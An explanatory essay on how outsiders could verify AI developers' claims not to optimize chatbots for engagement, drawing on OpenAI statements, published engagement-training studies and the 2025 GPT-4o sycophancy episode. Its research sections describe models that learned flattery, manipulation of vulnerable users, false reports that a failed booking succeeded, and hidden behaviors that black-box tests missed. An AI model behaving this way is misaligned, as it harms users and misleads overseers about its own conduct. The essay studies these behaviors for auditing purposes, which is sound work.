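# Independent verification of AI developers' claims not to optimize for engagement

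## What developers claim and what checking the claim requires

Engagement is a measure of how much people use a product, such as the time they spend in it, the messages they send, the sessions they open and how often they return. Social media companies have long tuned their feeds to raise it. Critics worry that AI companies could do the same with chatbots, for instance by making them flatter users or making conversations hard to leave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it does not build its product to maximize time spent. Outsiders cannot easily check this because developers train their models, run experiments and set their teams' targets in private. Independent verification means that someone who does not answer to the company, such as an academic, regulator or auditor, gathers enough evidence to confirm or refute the claim. The evidence needed depends on the claim's wording, which has changed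 from one statement to the next.

### The developers' statements

In a post of August 4, 2025, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention. "Instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks", it cared more about whether users left having done what they came to do, and it said that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But it also said that it pays attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", reasoning that people come back to what is useful. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and admitted that an update earlier in the year had made the model too agreeable.

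Retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month, is a measure of engagement, so OpenAI acknowledged watching one form of engagement. It claimed only that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. The phrase "pay attention" is vague. It could mean that managers glance at a retention chart once a month, or that no new version may lower retention.

OpenAI made a shorter and firmer promise when it prepared to sell advertising. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 16, 2026), the company wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also said that it puts user trust and user experience ahead of revenue. The promise about time spent does not cover how often users return or how many messages they send.

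OpenAI also publishes a long document on how its models should behave, the *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 version has a rule headed "No other objectives", which neither users nor outside developers can override because OpenAI gives it the highest level of authority. Under this rule, a model must not optimize for goals beyond those that its instructions and the Spec entail. The examples include revenue or upselling for OpenAI, self-preservation, and acting as an enforcer of laws or morality. They do not include time spent, although the list is explicitly open-ended. In March 2026, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI described the same rule as a commitment about its intentions, which are to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for "revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Because of the word "non-beneficial", someone who found that a new model lengthened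 conversations would still have to show that the extra time did not benefit users.

OpenAI revised the Spec in December 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and again in August 2026. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized the whole document under five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, support human agency, and show care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He found that the document's "red-line" principles, which include a ban on using the models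 for manipulation, had not changed. He also quotes a new passage that bears indirectly on engagement, in which OpenAI writes that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its capabilities where people most need them.

Even if OpenAI's outlook has not changed, its earlier commitments may not all still stand as worded, and verification depends on the exact wording. The October 2025 rule bound each model to the version of the Spec on which OpenAI had trained it, so anyone testing a model against the promise has to identify the dated version that applies to it.

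Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior the company intends its chatbot, Claude, to have. Anthropic says that the document plays a crucial role in training. It concedes that Claude may fall short of it and promises to be open about such gaps, for example in its system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. OpenAI also concedes that its models may fall short of the Spec, which it calls a target as well as a description. Such documents show what a company says it intends. A chatbot's departure from them does not by itself prove that the company lied, and even when the chatbot behaves as described, outsiders still do not know which metrics the company looked at while building it.

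### Subscriptions and advertising

ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra hour of chatting uses computing power without earning OpenAI anything. OpenAI earns money when they renew. A subscription business therefore has little reason to maximize time spent but a strong reason to bring users back, and OpenAI drew roughly this distinction in an August 2025 post. The company argued there that its goals match its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT really helps will stay subscribed for the long term.

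Advertising changes OpenAI's financial incentives. Its January 2026 plan would place ads below ChatGPT's answers for logged-in American adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription, but not on Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise. According to OpenAI's help page on ads in ChatGPT, advertisers can pay per view or per valid click, and the system picks ads based partly on the context and intent of the current conversation. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that by October 2026 OpenAI was describing a system in which a language model interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation and runs auctions for the ad space.

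Ad revenue is roughly the number of answers shown, times the share of answers that carry an ad, times the average price of an ad. If the share and the price stay fixed, ten percent more answers bring in ten percent more revenue. They may not stay fixed, since advertisers will pay little to appear beneath idle chat, so the incentive to increase use is strongest in conversations where the user is close to buying something. Still, on the tiers with ads, more use now brings in more revenue, which it does not under a flat fee. When OpenAI announced the ad test, it offered users who wanted to avoid ads the paid Plus and Pro plans, or an ad-free version of the free tier with a lower daily allowance.

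In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked how users could trust a model's answers if a company trained it to earn advertising money. OpenAI states in its principles that ads do not influence answers, but this does not rule out training a model to prolong conversations. A company could keep every sponsor's wishes out of the answers and still profit when conversations run longer.

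OpenAI's broader reply is that its long-term focus remains on products people find valuable enough to pay for, with ads as one part of a mixed income. This is a reasonable business argument and may well be correct, since a chatbot that wastes people's time could lose them to a rival. But people renew subscriptions out of habit as well as satisfaction, and the argument shows only that a company could prosper without maximizing engagement and may have a motive to try, not that OpenAI has done so.

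### How a chatbot update is made

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers typically start by showing it examples of good replies. Then they have it write its own replies, give each a score called a reward signal, and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score may come from paid raters, a second model that imitates them, automatic checks, or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

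In symbols, training searches for the model with the highest average value of r(x, y), where x is the conversation so far, y is the reply and r is the reward. Suppose that a developer sets

r = q + w · e

where q is a judgment of quality, e is a prediction of whether the user will send another message or come back tomorrow, and w is the weight on that prediction. With w above zero the developer is practicing direct engagement optimization: training or selecting a model on a measure of use itself.

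Setting w to zero removes direct engagement optimization but may leave indirect engagement optimization, which is training or selecting on something that tends to raise use, such as user approval. Whether it does depends on q. If q is based on what users approve of in the moment, and if users approve of flattery and return for more of it, training will increase use even though nobody made that a goal. This can happen without bad faith, and a developer may notice it late or never. The overly agreeable ChatGPT update of 2025 is the best-known suspected case.

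Post-training usually yields several candidate versions of a model, and the developer has to choose among them. Some evidence for this choice comes from tests that staff run before any user sees the model. For example, OpenAI published evaluations of emotional reliance in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Other evidence can come from an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results. The company then decides whether to launch a new version, perhaps using fixed launch criteria, which are results the version must reach before release.

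Choosing which model to release can optimize for engagement even if training did not. A company could train twenty candidates without using any measure of use, and they would still differ by accident in how often they end a reply with an inviting question. If the company released the one whose test group had the highest seven-day return rate, built the next twenty from it, and repeated the process, after a few rounds the chatbot would ask a great many inviting questions. This selection would have the same effect as a reward signal for engagement, but an inspector who read only the reward code would not detect it.

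A developer can also change a chatbot without any training by editing its system prompt, a set of instructions that may begin every conversation and that the user does not normally see. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models at the time, to make its default personality more conversational. Such an edit takes minutes and can change the tone of a very large number of conversations.

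The product also includes features outside the model. Memory carries details from one conversation into later ones, which can improve the answers but also make it harder to switch to a competitor. Notifications bring people back to the app. Suggested follow-ups let users send another message without writing it. A team that builds any of these features may have its own target, such as the share of suggestions that users click, and can pursue it without changing the model. These features may then affect the model too, if the developer uses conversations and ratings from the live product in the next round of post-training.

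### Four readings of the claim

"We do not optimize for engagement" can accordingly mean at least four things:

1. In training, no measure of engagement enters the reward signal or the choice of training data.
2. In launch decisions, no measure of engagement counts for or against releasing a version.
3. In product goals, no team has a target for engagement, whether for the chatbot as a whole or for a feature such as notifications.
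4. In behavior, the finished chatbot does not try to keep people talking or bring them back beyond what serves them, whatever its developer measured.

OpenAI's August 2025 remark about "measuring success" is best read as a claim about product goals, and it does not mention training. The word "optimize" in the January 2026 sentence could cover training, launch decisions and product goals, but the sentence applies only to time spent. The Model Spec is mainly about behavior, and OpenAI points out that it describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes memory and other features.

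A company can satisfy one reading of the claim while violating another. The twenty candidates above satisfy the claim about training but violate the one about launches. A company could keep engagement out of both and still give its notifications team a target for how many users return each week. It could also keep every measure of use out of every decision and still release a chatbot that discourages users from leaving, because indirect optimization uses no such measure and because training often has unintended results. OpenAI says that training can lag behind the Spec, can accidentally teach conduct that contradicts it, cannot cover every situation, and can produce the right answers for the wrong reasons, so that the model behaves wrongly in unfamiliar situations. Engagement-seeking behavior is therefore weak evidence of an engagement target.

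If outside testers find a brisk, candid assistant with no conversational tricks, they also can't conclude that its developer ignored engagement. The developer may have used return rates as a launch criterion, and the versions that passed may simply have been faster and more accurate.

Each reading also requires different evidence. For training, an investigator needs the reward definitions, the data sources and the history of the runs that led to a given model. For launches, they need the list of criteria, the A/B results that decision-makers saw and some record of their reasons. Product goals appear in planning documents, dashboards and staff performance targets. All of this requires inside access, whether the developer grants it or a court or regulator compels it.

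Anyone with an account, however, can test how a chatbot behaves. The October 2025 Spec includes a test case in which a user on the free plan, short of money, asks about upgrading. The model should say that the free plan may well be enough instead of pushing the paid one. OpenAI has also released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as much of the Spec as possible. A researcher can put such cases to the model, vary them and count the failures. The results show what the chatbot does under those conditions, but they are only weak evidence of what its developers intended.

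The claim that a model was not trained to optimize for engagement is easier to refute than to confirm, because it is a negative claim. A single reward formula with a term for return rates would refute it. To confirm it, an investigator would need to see every reward signal that shaped the model and have reason to believe that none was missing.

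## Chatbots trained openly on engagement and user feedback

Some developers have published the kind of reward formula that would refute OpenAI's claim not to optimize for engagement if an investigator found it there. Chai Research and Meta have both described how they made chatbots that people use more, and academics have trained small models on simulated approval to see what harm follows. This work shows what engagement optimization looks like in practice. It also gives outside testers positive controls, which are models whose training objective they already know. If a test misses engagement optimization in a model known to have been trained for it, the test cannot show that another model is free of it.

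### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system whose explicit goal was to get people to talk longer and come back more often. The researchers started with a version of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because they had found that ordinary dialogue data made the chatbot bland.

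They then used users' behavior to label which replies were engaging, because paying people to rate replies is slow and expensive. A reply got a 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and otherwise a 0. In a conversation with ten replies and K = 2, the first eight replies get a 1 because at least two user messages followed each of them. The last two get a 0, on the assumption that these replies put the user off. A second labeling scheme gave a reply a 0 if the user pressed the app's retry button to get a different one.

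Next, they trained a smaller language model, GPT-2, to predict the label from the conversation so far and the reply. With K = 1, its score is the estimated probability that the user will write back. This score is e in the earlier formula r = q + w · e, without the quality term q.

In the last step, which took place while people were chatting, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. The chatbot's parameters never changed. An inspector who examined only the chatbot's training would have found a model trained on novels, because the engagement objective was in a separate filter.

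Chai tested the filter by randomly assigning live users to the chatbot with or without the reward model and comparing conversation lengths over at least twelve hours. The increase in conversation length grew steadily with the amount of training data, reaching about 50 percent with 24 million labeled replies. The largest increase the paper reports is 70 percent. To measure retention, Chai gave separate groups of new users different reward models and followed them for thirty days. The table shows the changes compared with no reward model.

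| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The second row matters most for verification. A retry is a complaint about a reply, not a measure of use, and training on retries barely lengthened conversations. Yet it raised retention about twice as much as training on continued conversation did. Each retention figure has an error of about 4.5 points, so the gap is probably real. Training on retries therefore optimizes for engagement indirectly. A company that trained only on retries could truthfully say that it did not optimize for time spent, and still bring more users back than a company that did.

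The paper is visibly a draft, with "X%" in place of one result. It reports how long people talked and whether they returned, but not how the winning replies differed from the losing ones. But Irvine and colleagues released the conversations and labels, so other researchers can rebuild the reward model and examine those differences.

### Meta's experiments on its own products

Meta has since published two more detailed accounts. The first, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025), describes training the company's assistant, Meta AI, on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. The team chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent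 higher.

The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. It then compared three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each. A weight of 0.1 on hearts, with 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent. A weight of 0.3 on hearts raised the rate by 28 percent but cut the helpfulness score by 16 percent.

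The model's tone became more cheerful, but it also began to end conversations. People tend to give hearts when they are saying goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and in extreme cases the model said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A tester checking whether a chatbot clings to its users would have rated these versions better than the original, even though Meta had picked the reward with retention in mind.

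Han and colleagues also tested the reward model on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts. The model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. The team therefore recommends using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases predicted to please users less.

The second account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, which week-long A/B tests measured as breadth (how regularly users engaged at all) and depth (how much they engaged once they had started). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

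The reward for these models came mainly from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. The team also built models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but decided against using them directly as a reward because a chatbot could exploit them too easily. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT, which told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. The team still used the predictions to help pick training examples, and judged every new version by live engagement tests.

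It is hard to say what an outsider would have noticed. Between the first and last versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 percent. Preachy replies became rarer, and needless refusals on prompts from real users fell from over 20 percent to under 5. Most users would call these improvements, and a developer who cared only about quality might have made the same changes. The twelfth version was easier to recognize because its emoji use jumped, but it failed to raise engagement. The reward model scored it above its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user prompts, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. The team then deliberately optimized less aggressively. This milder optimization raised engagement more reliably and was also less conspicuous.

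### Harm in simulated conversations

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) measured manipulation, which neither company had set out to do. The study used simulated users because exposing real people to potentially manipulative models would be unethical and costly. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained Llama to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

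The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users tempted by drugs, violence or theft talked to a therapy chatbot and rewarded it for agreeing with them, and the model learned to encourage them. In the second, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of traveling. In the third, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as starting to smoke, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

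At first every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic. So in the therapy setting the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The background text given to the model described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. This earned the most reward because only the gameable users would approve of such encouragement.

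Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. When another model removed harmful booking conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

Results were less uniform in the later paper *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), which adapted three of the four settings and trained eleven models of up to 14 billion parameters. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the setting about risky decisions (+0.81). Larger models became cautious when their instructions cast them as therapists and called the user vulnerable, but they were better at exploiting vulnerability when they had to infer it from a validation-seeking style of writing. The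 rate of manipulation in one setting is therefore weak evidence of the rate in another.

Training models for audience approval can have similar effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Misleading content usually increased, but not always. The rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66 to as much as 4.79 percent for one model, Qwen, but fell from 7.78 to as little as 5.53 percent for the other, Llama.

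The most closely measured case, from October 2026, involves persuasion rather than engagement, but training for either rewards an effect on the user instead of the quality of a reply. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models act as prosecutors in trials from the records of London's Old Bailey court, while another model played a juror. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count every invented fact.

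The training worked very well with a juror who began at 10 percent. For the smaller of the two main models, the average rise in the juror's probability went from 49 to 86 points. The models also invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. They invented more in two settings where they had not trained, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Some of these inventions may not have been deliberate, since the models also became worse at recognizing their own inventions as false. But extra training that made them nearly perfect at recognizing fabrications hardly reduced their use of misleading or coercive tactics.

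A penalty for such tactics more than halved their number but considerably reduced persuasiveness. It worked better against coercive language than against distortion of the facts. A developer could therefore keep rewarding influence over users while training away its most noticeable signs.

### Trying outside tests on known cases

Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on their models, which served as positive controls. These are black-box tests, which use only a system's replies to given inputs. Many of the models scored about the same as before training, even though they were by then encouraging drug use or lying about bookings. The therapy model trained with users of whom 2 percent were gameable showed no difference in its scores. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm.

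The tests missed the bad behavior because they did not contain the cues that set it off. Another language model could recognize the more blatant cases when it read replies to the training prompts, but only the developer has those prompts, so an outside tester has to guess which users a model might treat differently. Eshuijs and colleagues found that most of the seven safety tests they ran before training could not predict which models would later behave badly. A sycophancy test predicted this well in the setting about risky decisions but not in the therapy setting.

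These failures affect how strongly a clean result supports a developer's claim. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that the developer did or did not optimize for engagement, and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary models. A clean result then lowers the probability of optimization from 50 to about 10 percent if the test catches 90 percent of positive controls, but only to 46 percent if it catches 20 percent. Without positive controls, the tester doesn't know which case applies.

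A test also needs enough posts to detect a change. At the rates El and Zou found for Qwen, 50 posts would include about one case of disinformation before training and two or three after, a difference that could easily be chance. A thousand posts would include about 17 cases before training and 48 after.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides ready-made controls in the form of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit to it. The behaviors include flattery and forming emotional bonds with users. An automated investigator reliably found these two just by chatting with the models, but across all the behaviors it succeeded in only 35.5 percent of attempts, or 58 percent with the best additional tool. Models that had learned a behavior from documents describing it were easier to catch than models that had learned it from example conversations,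 so a tester who practiced only on the first kind would be overconfident.

The AuditBench models, however, were directly taught to flatter; they didn't learn it because flattery kept users talking. Researchers can use them to check whether a tester can find flattery, but not whether flattery reveals an engagement objective. The models trained on feedback are better controls for that question.

Most of the openly trained chatbots have a weakness of their own because they learned from simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations and found that simulated users were more sycophantic and sought a relationship with the chatbot more. In the simulations by Eshuijs and colleagues, asking the user a question raised the reward in both advice settings, whereas Meta's models asked fewer follow-up questions after training on heart reactions from real users. These findings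 do not contradict each other, because the two rewards measured different things, but a tester who relied on the simulations and counted questions would have misjudged Meta's model. Simulation still has some value. When El and Zou showed real people sales pitches from before and after training, people chose the later ones 56 percent of the time. Simulators may also improve as developers build them from real behavior. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) used 636 million logged reactions from 2.5 million users of a Chinese platform.

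The developer of a commercial assistant probably combines many rewards, and any engagement term might carry little weight. The version of Meta AI with the smaller weight on hearts increased them by almost 10 percent without the repetitive goodbyes that exposed the version with the larger weight. Testers therefore need weak positive controls as well as strong ones. They could train several copies of a recent open model that differ only in the weight on predicted return visits, starting from zero, and find the smallest weight their test can detect.

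## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI came closest to publishing a reward formula for ChatGPT when it explained an update that went wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected examples from users. In one, a person claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. On May 2 it described the training, the tests and the decision to launch in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Employees later told journalists several things that the company had left out.

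### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mainly to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff separately tested many small post-training changes, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result. The reward signals measured whether a reply was correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users.

The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not explain what this signal measured.

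The weights given to the reward signals can determine whether training favors candid or flattering replies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.1 and the existing reward 0.9, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. The flattering reply scores higher once the weight on thumbs exceeds one third. At a weight of 0.4, for example, it leads by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

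In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Lambert (2025) inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this model had proved too easy to exploit. Reward models usually learn from raters' choices between two replies, whereas a thumbs rating concerns a single reply and comes only from users who choose to click. Lambert thought it was obvious why people press thumbs-down, but had long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up and suspected a link with replies that bait users. Meta found that users tended to give heart reactions while saying goodbye, which supports the general worry that clicks measure something other than quality.

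OpenAI could suspect the thumbs signal because it knew what it had changed, but an outsider who noticed the flattery could not have traced it to that signal, since sycophancy has other sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several model families. Some forms were already common before post-training began, and the largest single increase generally came when the models learned to imitate example replies.

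### The decision to launch

OpenAI described four kinds of review that a candidate model went through before release:

- **Offline evaluations** ran the model on fixed sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- **Expert spot checks**, which staff called "vibe checks", had experienced model designers talk to the model and judge whether it felt right.
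- **Safety evaluations** looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The most capable models went through further checks for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.
- **Small A/B tests** gave the model to some users and compared their thumbs ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and their "usage patterns".

OpenAI did not define "usage patterns", but the most natural reading is some measure of engagement. If so, the company confirmed that its launch reviews included such measures, though it did not say how much they counted.

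The April candidate did well on the offline evaluations, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance. No one had told the expert testers to look for it either. Some of them worried more about the change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

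The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured user approval, and the new reward had already trained the model to give replies that users approved of. If people like flattery, both the reward and the test will favor it. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as whether the model corrected users who were wrong.

OpenAI monitored use and feedback for the first two days after the launch. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began fully rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Outside testers therefore had only a few days to examine the update. They later lost easy access to its predecessors too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, when 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it daily.

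OpenAI promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check the announcements, but they cannot see whether a bad sycophancy score has ever stopped a release unless OpenAI tells them about a model it did not release.

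OpenAI made another promise in its first statement about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would change its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not say how it would measure this. It could survey users a month later. It could more easily count how many users came back, but then its remedy for sycophancy would itself be direct engagement optimization.

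### What employees told reporters

The New York Times published the fullest outside investigation in November 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers created many candidate versions of GPT-4o for the April update, then ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version that staff came to call HH stood out in these tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

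OpenAI had said only that the test users seemed to like the model. The Times report indicates that HH was the leading candidate partly because of retention. It does not establish that retention was decisive, because users also preferred HH's replies and OpenAI might have launched it for that reason alone.

The testers' objection was also more specific than OpenAI's description of it. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user too much. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Some staff had therefore noticed what looked like engagement-seeking before the launch. After the rollback, teams reviewed how they had made HH and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

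The rollback fixed less than OpenAI's account implied. The company wrote that users again had a version with "more balanced responses". That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly described the last couple of updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

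Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that a proposal to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break stalled for months. Safety researchers had suggested it but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said it stalled because some colleagues thought the study behind it was too small and poorly designed, so the delay may not show that the company was protecting its usage figures.

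A second investigation, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), covered user feedback in training for the Wall Street Journal. The reporters wrote that Altman told staff in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They also reported that earlier reliance on these signals had significantly raised the number of daily users shown on internal dashboards. A longer text of the article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, includes the method's internal name, "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on data distilled from their choices.

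User preferences had therefore shaped GPT-4o well before OpenAI added the thumbs signal. People who worked on the model told the Journal that some staff had warned that overusing user signals could make it unsafe. They also said that early versions trained heavily on these signals had barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, yet did far better than expected on LM Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. The votes do not show whether the models had become clearer or more pleasant, which is a real benefit, or merely more flattering. OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

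### Growth targets

In October 2025, two months after OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition in a message. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the message, which linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Journal report that ChatGPT fell short of OpenAI's goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

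Such targets don't measure only engagement, because a company can also reach them by attracting new users. But with a fixed number of users, the daily figure rises only if people come back on more days. If the reporting is accurate, OpenAI cannot truthfully claim that no team had a target that depended on how often people return. It could still be keeping its narrower promise about time spent, since people could open ChatGPT more often for shorter visits.

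OpenAI told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and gave the same reason as the August post for tracking return rates. But HH had higher return rates, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### How A/B tests can select for engagement

Lambert wrote in May 2025 that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose. Lambert disagreed and blamed a plain error in training and evaluation. People who train model behavior at the leading companies had told Lambert that they had more urgent problems than user retention. That may well be true of them, but the product team was watching return rates, and choosing which version to release can by itself optimize for engagement, as in the earlier example of the twenty candidates.

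Return rates are much easier to measure than helpfulness and closer to revenue, so companies are tempted to use them to decide which changes to release. Engineers may propose a change to improve coding or add a feature, but nearly every change to a language model also alters its behavior in ways they did not plan. If the company keeps the changes that bring users back, it also keeps the side effects that helped to bring them back. Some of these side effects make the model more useful, but others do not. For example, the model might agree too readily, offer another topic after it has answered the question, guess when admitting ignorance might send the user to a competitor, or encourage emotional attachment.

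A short calculation shows how much of this a company should expect. Call the first kind of effect usefulness and the second kind pull. An update changes the return rate by

R = u + p

where u is the part due to usefulness and p the part due to pull. Suppose that across candidate updates u and p are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances U and P. The variance of R is then U + P. Because u and p are independent, the covariance of p with R is just P. For normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is the covariance divided by the variance, times the observed value. An update that raised the return rate by g therefore has an expected pull of

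E[p | R = g] = P / (U + P) × g

Suppose the effects of usefulness and pull on the return rate have standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points. Then U = 0.64 and P = 0.36, and on average 36 percent of any observed gain comes from pull. The best of five such candidates should beat the average by about 1.16 points, of which about 0.42 come from pull. If the company repeats this five times, with fresh candidates each time and effects that add up, the return rate rises by 5.8 points, including 2.1 points that don't benefit users.

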